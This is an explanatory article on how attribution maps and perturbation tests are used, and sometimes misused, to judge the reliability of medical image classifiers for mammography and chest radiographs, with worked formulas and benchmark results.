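# Attribution maps and perturbation tests as reliability checks for medical image classifiers

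## Medical image classifiers and the two checks applied to them

A medical image classifier is a computer program that takes in an image, such as a mammogram or a chest radiograph, and returns a score for the presence of a disease. Most current classifiers are neural networks. Developers run the network on many images with known diagnoses and adjust its internal numbers, often millions of them, until the scores match the diagnoses, rather than writing rules for telling a tumour from healthy tissue. The trained network can be very accurate, but a doctor cannot tell from its internal numbers which features of an image produced a given score.

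Developers and researchers often use two checks to argue that a medical image classifier is reliable. An attribution map, also called a saliency map or heat map, scores each region of the image by its supposed influence on the prediction and shows the scores as a coloured overlay. A perturbation test measures how predictions change when someone alters the image, for instance by blurring it or adding noise. Both checks are easier to judge if the reader knows what a classifier's score is and how a clinic acts on it.

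### From pixels to a recall

In breast screening, a machine records four X-ray views of a woman's breasts, each a grid of pixels with numbers for brightness. The classifier turns those numbers into a single score, between 0 and 1 in this example. Someone has to choose a threshold to turn the score into a decision. If the threshold is 0.30, a woman with a score of 0.42 is recalled for further imaging and perhaps a biopsy, while a woman with a score of 0.12 is not invited back until the next screening round. A score of 0.42 does not necessarily mean a 42% chance of cancer. Many programmes also have two readers for every mammogram, and where software replaces one of them, a panel may settle disagreements before anyone contacts the woman.

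Sensitivity and specificity describe how well a threshold works. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags (true positives). Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears (true negatives). Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, measured both for Google's mammography system on the past images of 115,973 women in the UK's National Health Service. Cancer turned up in 1.7% of them within 39 months. The system's sensitivity was 0.541 and its specificity 0.943. Per 1,000 women, that works out as follows:

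| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer within 39 months | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| No cancer | 56 | 927 | 983 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

About one in seven flagged women had cancer. The sensitivity looks low partly because the count includes cancers found between screening rounds or at the next round three years later, some of which may not have been visible on the first images. Sensitivity was 0.913 when only cancers found at the original screen were counted. The first human reader's sensitivity was 0.437 by the stricter 39-month standard.

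Low prevalence makes accuracy misleading. A program that recalled nobody would be correct for 98.3% of these women but useless, because it would miss every cancer. Missed cancers are few, but *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a missed cancer "presents later and worse". False alarms do far less harm per person, through anxiety and needless procedures, but affect many more people.

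Screening programmes track missed cancers through interval cancers, which women discover between screening rounds after a screen that did not detect them. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI support, HealthDay (2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Not all interval cancers are reading errors. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reported that radiologists who re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 interval cancers found visible signs in only 37.

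A third measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing products with different scales but also means it can hide problems. Ciurescu and colleagues call it a poor summary for screening, because it averages over thresholds that no programme would use, and two systems with the same AUROC can behave very differently at the threshold that matters. Kelly and colleagues found a similar problem when they ran Google's system silently alongside human readers at 12 London sites. The system still ranked cases well, with AUROC staying at 0.98, but the threshold had been chosen on older images and no longer suited the new ones. The system flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3%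 for the first human reader.

### Why a high test score does not settle the matter

Developers usually test a classifier on images held back from training, which tend to come from the same hospitals as the training images. A high score on this test is evidence in the classifier's favor, but the classifier may still rely on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026) mentions classifiers for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, that relied on the chest drain doctors insert to treat it. Such a classifier scores well on patients who already have a drain but may miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

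Besides drains, *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) lists cues such as markers that reveal the hospital or ward, and traces of a patient's age, sex and body size. A model may rely on more than one cue, and people can suspect this reliance without identifying the cue. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, trained classifiers on whole chest radiographs and found that the classifiers did better with the lungs blacked out than with only the lungs showing, even for pneumonia. An ordinary test set doesn't reveal this problem because its images contain the same cues as the training set.

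A model can also fail at a new hospital without relying on a shortcut, because the images there look different. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) applied one commercial classifier, with one threshold, to mammograms from three makes of machine in a Swiss screening programme. Sensitivity was 90.5% on the Siemens and GE machines and 65.7% on the Philips machine, whose images generally received much lower scores. A separate threshold for the Philips machine raised its sensitivity only to 77.1%. The Philips figures are based on 35 cancers among 5,764 mammograms, and the 95% confidence interval around 65.7% runs from 48% to 81%. Low prevalence therefore makes a harmful drop in sensitivity hard to measure.

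Across 14 studies of mammography classifiers, Ciurescu and colleagues calculated an average AUROC of 0.89, with a 95% prediction interval (the range in which a new study's result should fall) of 0.73 to 0.96. Because this range is wide, a programme director can learn little from the average alone about how well a classifier would perform in her own clinic.

### One example of each check

*FLIFuse* (2026) describes a network that sorts chest radiographs into normal, viral pneumonia and bacterial pneumonia. The network gave one radiograph a score of 95.93% for bacterial pneumonia. The developers then used Grad-CAM, a widely used method, to compute an attribution map. Its hottest colours lay largely over the consolidation, the part of the lung where fluid and inflammatory cells had replaced air, and the developers took this match to show that the model was interpretable. The map is post-hoc,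 meaning that it was computed after training, from a model that was not designed to produce explanations.

Other papers offer more evidence or draw stronger conclusions. Clinicians reviewed 100 maps from *PulmoX-Net* (2026), another chest radiograph classifier, and gave them a mean plausibility of 4.39 out of 5, while noting visible attention to artefacts in 9%. All 100 maps came from correctly classified images, so the review does not show what maps look like when the classifier is wrong. *A spatial correlation-guided deep fusion framework for multimodal lung cancer classification* (2026) concludes from maps of 15 CT test cases that the model's 98% accuracy comes from "medically relevant features rather than spurious correlations", and presents this as support for clinical trust and regulatory approval. This is the full argument from maps to reliability, and it requires much more evidence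 than a good match between colours and anatomy.

A perturbation test on chest radiographs does not require an attribution map. In *Evaluating the Impact of Radiographic Noise on Chest X-ray Semantic Segmentation*, Jiu, Nijjer and colleagues (2025) simulated the grain that appears when too few X-ray photons reach the detector. They lowered the simulated count in steps from 1,000 photons per pixel to 10 and measured how well classifiers performed. When the task was to distinguish pneumothorax from atelectasis (loss of air from part of the lung), AUROC fell by as much as 0.355, enough to take a good classifier close to chance. However, the noisiest settings go well beyond routine low-dose imaging, and Jiu and colleagues describe them as stress tests.

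Testers can apply random perturbations and count how often the prediction stays correct, or they can search for the small change that does the most damage. The first method measures probabilistic robustness and the second measures worst-case robustness, a distinction Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) make in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*. Some studies use both methods. For example, *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) tests chest radiograph models with random noise, shifts in brightness and contrast, and searches for damaging changes.

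### Four questions that a check might answer

Much of the disagreement over these checks comes from treating an answer to one question as an answer to another.

**Plausibility** is the agreement between an attribution map and what a clinician would consider relevant. A radiologist can judge it by eye, or a researcher can compare the map with an outline drawn by an expert.

**Faithfulness** is how well an attribution map reflects what the model's output depends on, whether or not that is medically sensible. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) requires a map to identify every region with a substantial influence on the output and no others. Testing this means changing the image or the model and recording what happens to the output, so medical expertise does not help much.

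A model has prediction robustness if it keeps its correct predictions when images are perturbed. Accuracy on clean images is a weak guide to robustness. One network that Zhang and colleagues tested on images of bowel tissue classified 90.7% of clean images correctly, but its probability of a correct prediction under random motion blur was about 40%.

External validity is the extent to which a model works on new patients. External validation tests this directly by running the finished model on patients from sites or populations that did not supply its training data. Robustness to simulated noise is evidence of external validity only to the extent that images from new sites differ from the training images in the ways the tester simulated.

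An attribution map is stable if it changes little when someone alters the image without changing the prediction. Stability is easy to mistake for faithfulness. *CAMEO* (2026), a project on skin conditions, measures stability by adding noise too faint to see, recomputing the map three times and scoring each new map's similarity to the original. *CAMEO* takes a high score to mean that the map is anchored in a real property of the image. That may be right, but the property could be a ruler or a patch of background. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) points out that a map can consistently highlight a shortcut.

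Two invented cases show that a faithful map, a plausible map and a robust prediction don't always occur together. In the first, a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine that stamps PORTABLE in the corner of every image. A pneumonia classifier trained there gives one patient's radiograph a score of 0.91, and the attribution map highlights the stamp but not the lungs. Painting out the stamp lowers the score to 0.15, while painting out only the pneumonia barely changes it. The map is faithful, but no doctor would find it plausible. The prediction may well be robust too, since moderate blur and brightness shifts leave the stamp intact. At a hospital whose machines print no stamp, the same classifier would miss many cases. The map reveals this problem, which helps if someone looks at it and acts.

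A different classifier gives a score of 0.88 to a radiograph with a white patch of pneumonia at the base of the right lung. The map highlights the patch, and the radiologist is satisfied. When a tester replaces the patch with healthy-looking lung, the score falls only to 0.86. The mapping method has picked out a bright, sharp-edged structure, but the output depends on something else. Durak and colleagues consider this the more worrying failure because the map looks just like a faithful one. The classifier isn't necessarily bad. Its output may depend on another stamp or on a genuine sign, such as fluid around the other lung, and the map doesn't show which. If it depends on a genuine sign, the classifier might do perfectly well at another hospital.

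The two checks can also disagree on real classifiers, though rarely so clearly. Akter and colleagues trained a brain tumour classifier with and without an extra objective that rewards maps for staying consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. The map's strongest point fell inside the radiologists' tumour outline in 36% of MRI slices with the objective, compared with 27% without it. On three tests of faithfulness, the new model scored better on one, the old model scored better on another, and the third showed no difference. Both versions classified pituitary tumours correctly more than 94% of the time, but the map's strongest point lay inside the tumour in fewer than 13% of slices. These figures do not show whether the classifiers used evidence outside the tumour or the maps misplaced the evidence that the classifiers used.

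## How attribution maps are calculated

A neural network does not store a list of important pixels, so an attribution method has to calculate importance from something else, and the resulting map can misplace the evidence the classifier used. Of the main methods, some use the slope of the score, some use the network's internal grids, and others compare the image with an altered copy.

In the formulas below, x is the image, xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, and f(x) is the classifier's score for one diagnosis. Most methods use the raw score, before the network converts it to a value between 0 and 1, so f(x) can be negative or greater than 1.

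### The input gradient

The simplest method measures how steeply the score changes when one pixel gets slightly brighter. This slope is the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ. A program runs the image through the network, picks the score for one diagnosis, and works backwards through the layers with the chain rule of calculus. One backward pass gives the slope for every pixel, and the map shows its size:

Mᵢ = |∂f(x)/∂xᵢ|

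For a colour image, such as a retinal photograph, the program keeps the largest value among the red, green and blue channels, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*.

The gradient accurately predicts the effect of very small changes. If a pixel has a slope of 0.3, brightening it by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.003. A pixel that never affects the score always gets zero, but a pixel that matters a great deal can also get zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input, x, whose score equals x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero and the map is blank, even though setting x to 0 would lower the score from 1 to 0.

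Taking the absolute value also discards the sign. Bhati, Neha and Amiruzzaman (2024), in *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques*, point out that the resulting map does not separate pixels that support a diagnosis from pixels that count against it.

Gradient maps tend to look speckled. SmoothGrad, a common remedy, adds random noise to the image many times and averages the resulting maps. Sarpong and Commey (2026) state in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that averaging the signed gradients gives the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the network. The averaged map therefore describes a slightly different function from the one that produced the diagnosis.

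### Grad-CAM and HiResCAM

Grad-CAM, the method behind the pneumonia map in *FLIFuse*, works on convolutional networks. These networks slide small filters over the image, layer after layer. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter's pattern occurs in each place. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the last convolutional layer because its filters respond to complex patterns, such as parts of objects, while its grids still preserve location. The method has five steps:

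1. Run the image through the network and record the feature maps A¹, A² and so on.
2. Calculate the gradient of the score with respect to every cell of every feature map.
3. Average the gradients within each feature map to get one weight, αₖ, per map.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results, and replace negative numbers with zero, an operation with the name ReLU.
5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image and colour it.

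With Z as the number of cells in a grid, the formulas are:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂f/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

The calculation can be done by hand for two feature maps of four cells each. Suppose the first map has a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of −0.25, so the second filter's pattern counts against the diagnosis.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A¹ | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
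| A² | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 × A¹ | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.25 × A² | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Weighted sum | 2 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Final map, after ReLU | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The final map shows one hot cell and none of the evidence against the diagnosis. Many networks end by averaging each feature map and adding up the averages with fixed weights. In these networks, the four cells of the weighted sum add up to the score, apart from a constant: 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. Another patient with the same first feature map and an empty second one would get the same final map, but a score of 2 instead of 0.5.

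Selvaraju and colleagues removed negative values because they thought negative cells probably belong to other categories. They also found that maps located objects less well when they kept the negative values. Their reasoning makes sense for a photograph of a cat and a dog, but in a diagnostic image, a negative cell may contain a sign that the patient is healthy, which a doctor might want to know.

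Information also disappears in step 3. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, showed that averaging the gradients can make Grad-CAM highlight places that did not raise the score. Their alternative, HiResCAM, skips the averaging and multiplies each cell by its own gradient (⊙ means multiplying matching cells):

H = Σₖ (∂f/∂Aᵏ) ⊙ Aᵏ

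Suppose the four gradients for the first feature map are −1, 1, 1 and 1, starting at the top left. Their average is still 0.5, so Grad-CAM produces the same map as before, with the top-left cell as the only highlighted cell. HiResCAM gives that cell −1 × 4 = −4, which means the cell lowered the score more than any other.

Draelos and Carin proved that HiResCAM avoids this error when a network ends in a single fully connected layer, which multiplies every cell by its own fixed weight and adds up the results. In such a network, the cells of the HiResCAM map, before any ReLU, add up to the score, apart from a constant. Popular designs such as ResNet and DenseNet average each feature map before the last layer, so all the gradients within a feature map are equal, and HiResCAM and Grad-CAM produce the same map. For networks that end in several fully connected layers, neither method is guaranteed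 to avoid the error.

Viewers may prefer Grad-CAM's map even though it has the weaker guarantee. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers both maps for 250 pairings, each consisting of an everyday photograph and an object in it. For most kinds of object, the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's highlight to be larger, rounder and more focused on the object.

### Why the highlights look like blobs

The last convolutional layer typically has a grid of only 7 × 7 or 14 × 14 cells for an image of 224 × 224 pixels, as Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*. The program blends neighbouring cells to stretch the 49 values of a 7 × 7 map over the overlay's 50,176 pixels. This turns a single high value into a smooth, round glow, but the smoothness carries no information about the patient.

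If a radiograph is 35 cm wide, each cell of a 7 × 7 grid covers a 5 cm square. A lung nodule 1 cm wide and a metal marker beside it can fall in the same cell and get the same colour. The edge of the highlighted area also doesn't mark the edge of the finding. This matters in dermatology, where a doctor may need to judge whether the border of a mole is irregular, as Domeniconi and colleagues point out.

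Earlier layers have finer grids, such as 56 × 56, but their filters respond to simple edges and textures, and maps made from them are usually noisier. HiResCAM does not solve the problem of low resolution, because its guarantee applies to the cells of the coarse grid. Each cell also draws on an area of the image larger than its own square, because the filters of successive layers overlap.

### Integrated Gradients and its baseline

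Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to fix the flat-slope problem. The method needs a second image, the baseline x′, that stands for the absence of the evidence. The program blends the baseline into the patient's image in small steps, calculates the gradient at each step, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by how much the pixel differs between the two images:

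IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

In the one-input network example, the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. The slope is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second half, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying this by the difference of 2 between the input and the baseline gives 1, which is the full change in the score.

This result reflects a general property called completeness, which means that the values of all the pixels add up to f(x) − f(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct total, and they advise developers to check the sum. The method also has a property called linearity, which *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) recommends for systems in which several models vote. If a product averages the scores of three networks, its map is the average of their three maps.

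Integrated Gradients keeps the sign of each value, whereas Grad-CAM's last steps remove negative values. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a classifier for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina. In one photograph's map, the values were positive around the rims of the lesions and negative inside them. They concluded that the network was responding to the lesions' boundaries.

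The method needs a baseline image because it divides up the difference between the score of the image being explained, say 0.9, and the score of the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image for object recognition because it contains no objects and scores near zero. On a radiograph, however, black can indicate disease. Air lets X-rays through and appears dark, so a pneumothorax appears as a dark area where lung should be.

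Because of the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), a pixel equal to the baseline gets an attribution of zero, however much the score depends on it. Suppose a pixel inside the pneumothorax has a brightness of 0.02, healthy lung in the same place would have 0.30, and the average slope is −2, since brightening this area lowers the score for pneumothorax. With a black baseline, the pixel gets (0.02 − 0) × −2 = −0.04, which is small and has the wrong sign. With healthy lung as the baseline and the same average slope, it gets (0.02 − 0.30) × −2 = 0.56.

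### Using a healthy version of the patient as the baseline

Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, using baselines that show the same patient without the disease. No such image exists for a real patient, so they generated one in two ways. In one, a variational autoencoder compressed the image into a short code, and they adjusted the code until the classifier was 99% confident that the decoded image was normal. In the other, a diffusion model added noise to the image and then removed it while steering towards healthy anatomy, without using the classifier.

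The study used three datasets: pressure recordings from the oesophagus (manometry), chest radiographs with and without pneumothorax, and brain MRI scans with and without tumours. In the manometry recordings, weak or absent pressure can be the sign of disease. The study evaluated the maps on diseased cases with outlines of the abnormal area, using 80 cases from manometry, 263 from radiographs and 277 from MRI. The table gives the average share of each map's total attribution that fell outside the outline, so lower is better.

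| Baseline | Manometry | Chest radiographs | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| White | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Blurred copy of the image | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 50 random training images, maps averaged | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Healthy version, autoencoder | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Healthy version, diffusion | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

The healthy baselines helped most on manometry, where the sign of disease is often something missing. On brain MRI, where tumours mostly appear bright, the black baseline already did fairly well. The results on chest radiographs were less convincing. A blurred copy did slightly better than the autoencoder's healthy version, and even the best baseline left 85% of the attribution outside the pneumothorax.

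These figures measure plausibility, but a separate experiment by Geiger and colleagues came closer to measuring faithfulness. They inserted tumour-shaped objects into half of a set of healthy brain scans and trained a classifier to detect the objects. They therefore had the healthy original of every altered scan, and the object was the only systematic difference between the two groups. The maps gradually got worse as the baseline moved from the healthy original towards a black image.

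A healthy baseline can also hide a shortcut. In the invented case of the hospital that stamps PORTABLE on its radiographs, the classifier's score of 0.91 depended on the stamp. If a generator removes the pneumonia but leaves the stamp, the stamp is the same in both images and receives an attribution of exactly zero. Completeness makes the problem detectable, because the baseline would still score about 0.90 and the attributions would sum to only 0.01. Geiger and colleagues require a baseline to score close to neutral, which would rule this one out. Someone still has to check the score, because programs commonly rescale a map's colours to its own highest value, so a map with tiny attributions can look as vivid as any other.

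### Occlusion

Occlusion involves no gradients. A program covers one patch of the image, for instance with a grey square, runs the classifier again, and records how far the score drops. It then moves the square and repeats this until it has covered the whole image. For a patch r:

Oᵣ = f(x) − f(x with patch r covered)

An occlusion map is made by covering one patch of the image at a time and recording how the classifier's score changes, an approach that Selvaraju and colleagues credit to Zeiler and Fergus. It is the easiest map to interpret because it works on any classifier, including a commercial product whose inner workings are secret, and each value is a measured change in the score. However, the value only describes the effect of covering that patch with that colour. A grey square on a radiograph is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may drop because the image is unfamiliar.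 The same problem arises in choosing a baseline and in tests that delete the highlighted regions.

Occlusion can miss evidence that occurs twice. If a patient has pneumonia in both lungs and either patch is enough for a high score, covering only one doesn't change the score. Both patches therefore get an attribution of zero, even though covering them together would lower the score.

The method is also slow. With a square 16 pixels wide that moves 8 pixels at a time, a 224 × 224 pixel image takes 729 runs of the classifier, while Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Bhati and colleagues call the method's computing demand a major limitation because it grows with the resolution of the image and the map.

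### Attention rollout and class-agnostic maps

Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches, for example in a 14 × 14 grid, and add one extra element, the class token, from which they calculate the final scores. Each layer updates every element with a weighted mixture of all the elements. The weights, called attention weights, are never negative and add up to 1 for each element being updated.

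Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed attention rollout in 2020, originally for language models, to trace this mixing back to the input. A layer usually has several sets of attention weights, so the program first averages them into one table, W. Each element also carries its old content forward, and the program allows for this by averaging W with the identity matrix I, the table in which every element attends only to itself. It then multiplies the tables of all the layers, from the last to the first:

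R = (½W_L + ½I) × … × (½W₂ + ½I) × (½W₁ + ½I)

The row of R for the class token gives one number per patch, and these numbers form the map.

A network with two layers and two patches, P and Q, shows why the multiplication matters. In the second layer, the class token's weights after averaging with the identity matrix are 0.6 for itself, 0.3 for P and 0.1 for Q, so P seems three times as important as Q. But half of P's content came from Q in the first layer, while Q and the class token were unchanged. Q's total is therefore 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is higher than P's total of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

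In rollout, the class token's row always adds up to 1, whatever the score is. The formula uses the attention weights but omits the content that the elements pass on, the other calculations in each layer, and the final step that turns the class token into a diagnosis. Sundararajan and colleagues raised a similar objection to using attention as an explanation in an older kind of network, where attention was only one of several routes from input to output.

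Attention rollout is class-agnostic because f does not appear in its formula. It produces one map per image, so if a transformer reports both pneumonia and an enlarged heart, the same map accompanies both findings. The map may show where information came from, but it can't show which patch supported which finding. Grad-CAM, HiResCAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion are class-specific. Each starts from the score for one diagnosis, so it can produce a different map for another.

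An attribution method can produce nearly the same map for every class, even when it calculates each map from that class's score alone. Selvaraju and colleagues showed this with guided backpropagation, a variant of the input gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, its maps for the two animals were almost identical, while Grad-CAM highlighted each animal separately. The plain input gradient has a related weakness when a classifier has a single score for disease versus no disease. Reversing that score changes the sign of every slope but not its size, so a map of the sizes is the same for both classes.

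### When methods disagree about the same image

Draelos and Carin applied Grad-CAM and HiResCAM to the same network and the same chest CT scans, for two lung abnormalities, and the maps disagreed. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall, which would lead a radiologist to suspect that the network was relying on a shortcut. They present these as chosen illustrations, so the examples do not show how often the two methods disagree.

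Wider comparisons suggest that attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction (1 would mean that both methods ranked the features in the same order). Changing the network can also change the map. In *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers*, Sengupta and Anastasio (2026) obtained different maps for enlarged hearts from two classifiers of similar accuracy.

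Attribution methods can disagree even on a very simple function. Suppose a classifier's score for a disease equals the strength of the weaker of two signs, so f = min(x₁, x₂). In one patient, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, so the score is 1. The baseline for both signs is 0. Sundararajan and colleagues use this function to compare Integrated Gradients with the Shapley method, which adds the signs one at a time in every possible order and averages the changes in the score. The table also includes the input gradient and occlusion.

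| Method | First sign | Second sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley method | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 2 |

All four rows are correct. Integrated Gradients gives the first sign all the credit because that sign is weaker throughout the path, so it alone limits the score. The Shapley method splits the credit because neither sign raises the score without the other. Occlusion gives each sign full credit because removing either one reduces the score to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring their own answer to the Shapley method's is "somewhat subjective".

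Wang and colleagues point out that a map of a 224 × 224 image has 50,176 unknown values that must add up to a single number given by the prediction, and infinitely many maps satisfy that condition. Researchers narrow the choice with axioms, which are properties they think any good method should have, such as completeness or giving zero to a pixel that has no effect. Another axiom, symmetry, requires equal credit for two inputs that play the same role and have the same values. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies symmetry among those that follow a single path from baseline to image. The Shapley method averages over many paths and satisfies the same axioms, so the proof still leaves more than one candidate, and it doesn't determine which baseline to use.

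Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two maps is correct is usually the wrong question, and that researchers should report the assumptions behind each map. That doesn't excuse every conflict between maps. When a network ends in a single fully connected layer, arithmetic determines whether a given cell raised or lowered the score compared with an empty cell, and Grad-CAM can get this wrong. But arithmetic can't settle whether the weaker of two signs should get all the credit or half of it, because that depends on whether the doctor wants to know what held the score back or how much the score would fall without each sign.

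## Comparing attribution maps with outlines drawn by experts

Attribution methods can disagree about the same image, so many researchers look for an outside standard, usually a doctor's opinion of where the disease is. If a map highlights the same place, they count this in favour of the map and often of the classifier too. The comparison measures plausibility, and it ranges from a glance at a few overlays to pixel-by-pixel scoring against expert outlines.

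### Judging a few maps by eye

Dahes (2025), in *Proof of Concept for Mammography Classification with Enhanced Compactness and Separability Modules*, trained three networks to sort mammograms into normal, benign and malignant. The best, based on InceptionV3, classified 98.7% of the test images correctly. Dahes made Grad-CAM maps for some cancers that this network classified correctly and some that it missed. In the correct cases, the highlighted areas lay directly over the tumours, which Dahes described as "confirming that the model focused on relevant pathology".

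This conclusion assumes that the map is faithful. If Grad-CAM misplaced the evidence, heat over a tumour would not show what the network used. The conclusion also assumes that the displayed cases are typical, but Dahes picked correct, high-confidence predictions from a test set of several thousand images. Tumours are often bright and dense, so a map that just followed bright tissue would cover many of them.

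The missed cancers make the inference harder to defend. When InceptionV3 called a malignant tumour benign, its map still showed heat, which Dahes judged "insufficient to discriminate the class". When another network called cancers normal, its maps showed no relevant heat, and Dahes attributed the failure to this. Dahes had not fixed a rule in advance for reading the maps, so any outcome could be explained afterwards. Dahes concedes that Grad-CAM shows where a model concentrates but not why it reaches a decision.

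Visual inspection is still common in published work. Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, reviewed 14 journal studies and found that five judged explanations only by eye. Seven measured explanation quality on their own data, and two did so on data from elsewhere.

### Turning agreement into a score

To measure agreement, a researcher asks an expert to outline the disease and turns the map into an outline as well, by keeping only the pixels above a cut-off. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area inside both outlines divided by the area inside at least one of them:

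IoU = area in both / area in either

If a radiologist's outline covers 40 small squares of a radiograph, the map's hot region covers 60, and 20 squares lie in both, the two regions together cover 40 + 60 − 20 = 80 squares. The IoU is then 20/80 = 0.25. Some papers instead report the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, here 40/100 = 0.40. Both scores rank overlaps in the same order, but Dice is higher unless the regions match exactly or don't overlap at all.

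Two maps can both have an IoU of 0.25 even if one misses half of the disease and the other covers all of it. For example, if the radiologist's outline contains 40 squares, a hot region of 160 squares that covers the whole outline has an IoU of 40/160 = 0.25, because it is four times too large.

The pointing game counts a hit if the pixel with the highest attribution lies inside the expert's outline, and the hit rate is the share of cases with a hit. The size and shape of the highlighted region don't affect the score, so blurry maps are penalized less, but the result for each case depends on a single pixel.

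IoU also depends on the cut-off. In *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, Qiu (2026) varied the cut-off for maps made with class activation mapping, the forerunner of Grad-CAM. Qiu drew a box around each hot region and compared these boxes with 984 drawn by radiologists. With the cut-off at half of the map's range, the typical box was 5.9 times as large as the radiologist's. Raising the cut-off to three quarters reduced this to 1.45 times. The share of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.1 rose from 53% to 59%, while the share with at least 0.5 fell from 14% to 6%. The network and the maps were the same throughout, so researchers could report better or worse localisation just by choosing a different cut-off.

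### Seven methods against radiologists

The main benchmark for later work comes from Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. They tested seven attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, on ten findings in 668 chest radiographs from 500 patients. Two radiologists with 18 and 27 years of experience drew the reference outlines. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each, and their agreement with the reference gave a human benchmark for the maps. The outlines form the CheXlocalize dataset.

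Grad-CAM on the DenseNet-121 network generally did best, so Saporta and colleagues compared that combination with the radiologists. They scored only cases where the finding was present and the map had marked it, to keep classification errors from counting against the maps. They also averaged maps over many trained versions of the network. A single network did worse on all ten findings by IoU, so the published comparison somewhat favors the maps.

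Even so, the maps' average IoU was 24.0% below the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 18.2% to 29.6%), and their hit rate was 29.4% below it (23.1% to 35.5%). These are relative gaps, so if the radiologists scored 0.50, a map 24% lower would score 0.38. The maps did significantly worse than the radiologists on five of the ten findings by IoU and on seven by hit rate.

The gap was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2% by IoU and 65.9% by hit rate. Maps matched the reference less well when a finding was small, elongated or irregular in shape, likely because Grad-CAM produced a coarse 14 × 14 grid of values here, which the program stretched over radiographs about 2,000 pixels wide.

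The network detected support devices, such as pacemakers, catheters and breathing tubes, well, but its maps located them poorly. Its AUROC for these devices was 0.969, among the highest of the ten findings, while the maps' IoU was 0.163 and their hit rate 0.355. A thin tube covers few pixels, so a blurry map is unlikely to get a high IoU. The low hit rate is harder to explain, because the hottest pixel missed the device in almost two thirds of cases. The network may have recognised these patients partly by other signs of serious illness, or the coarse map may have peaked beside the tube.

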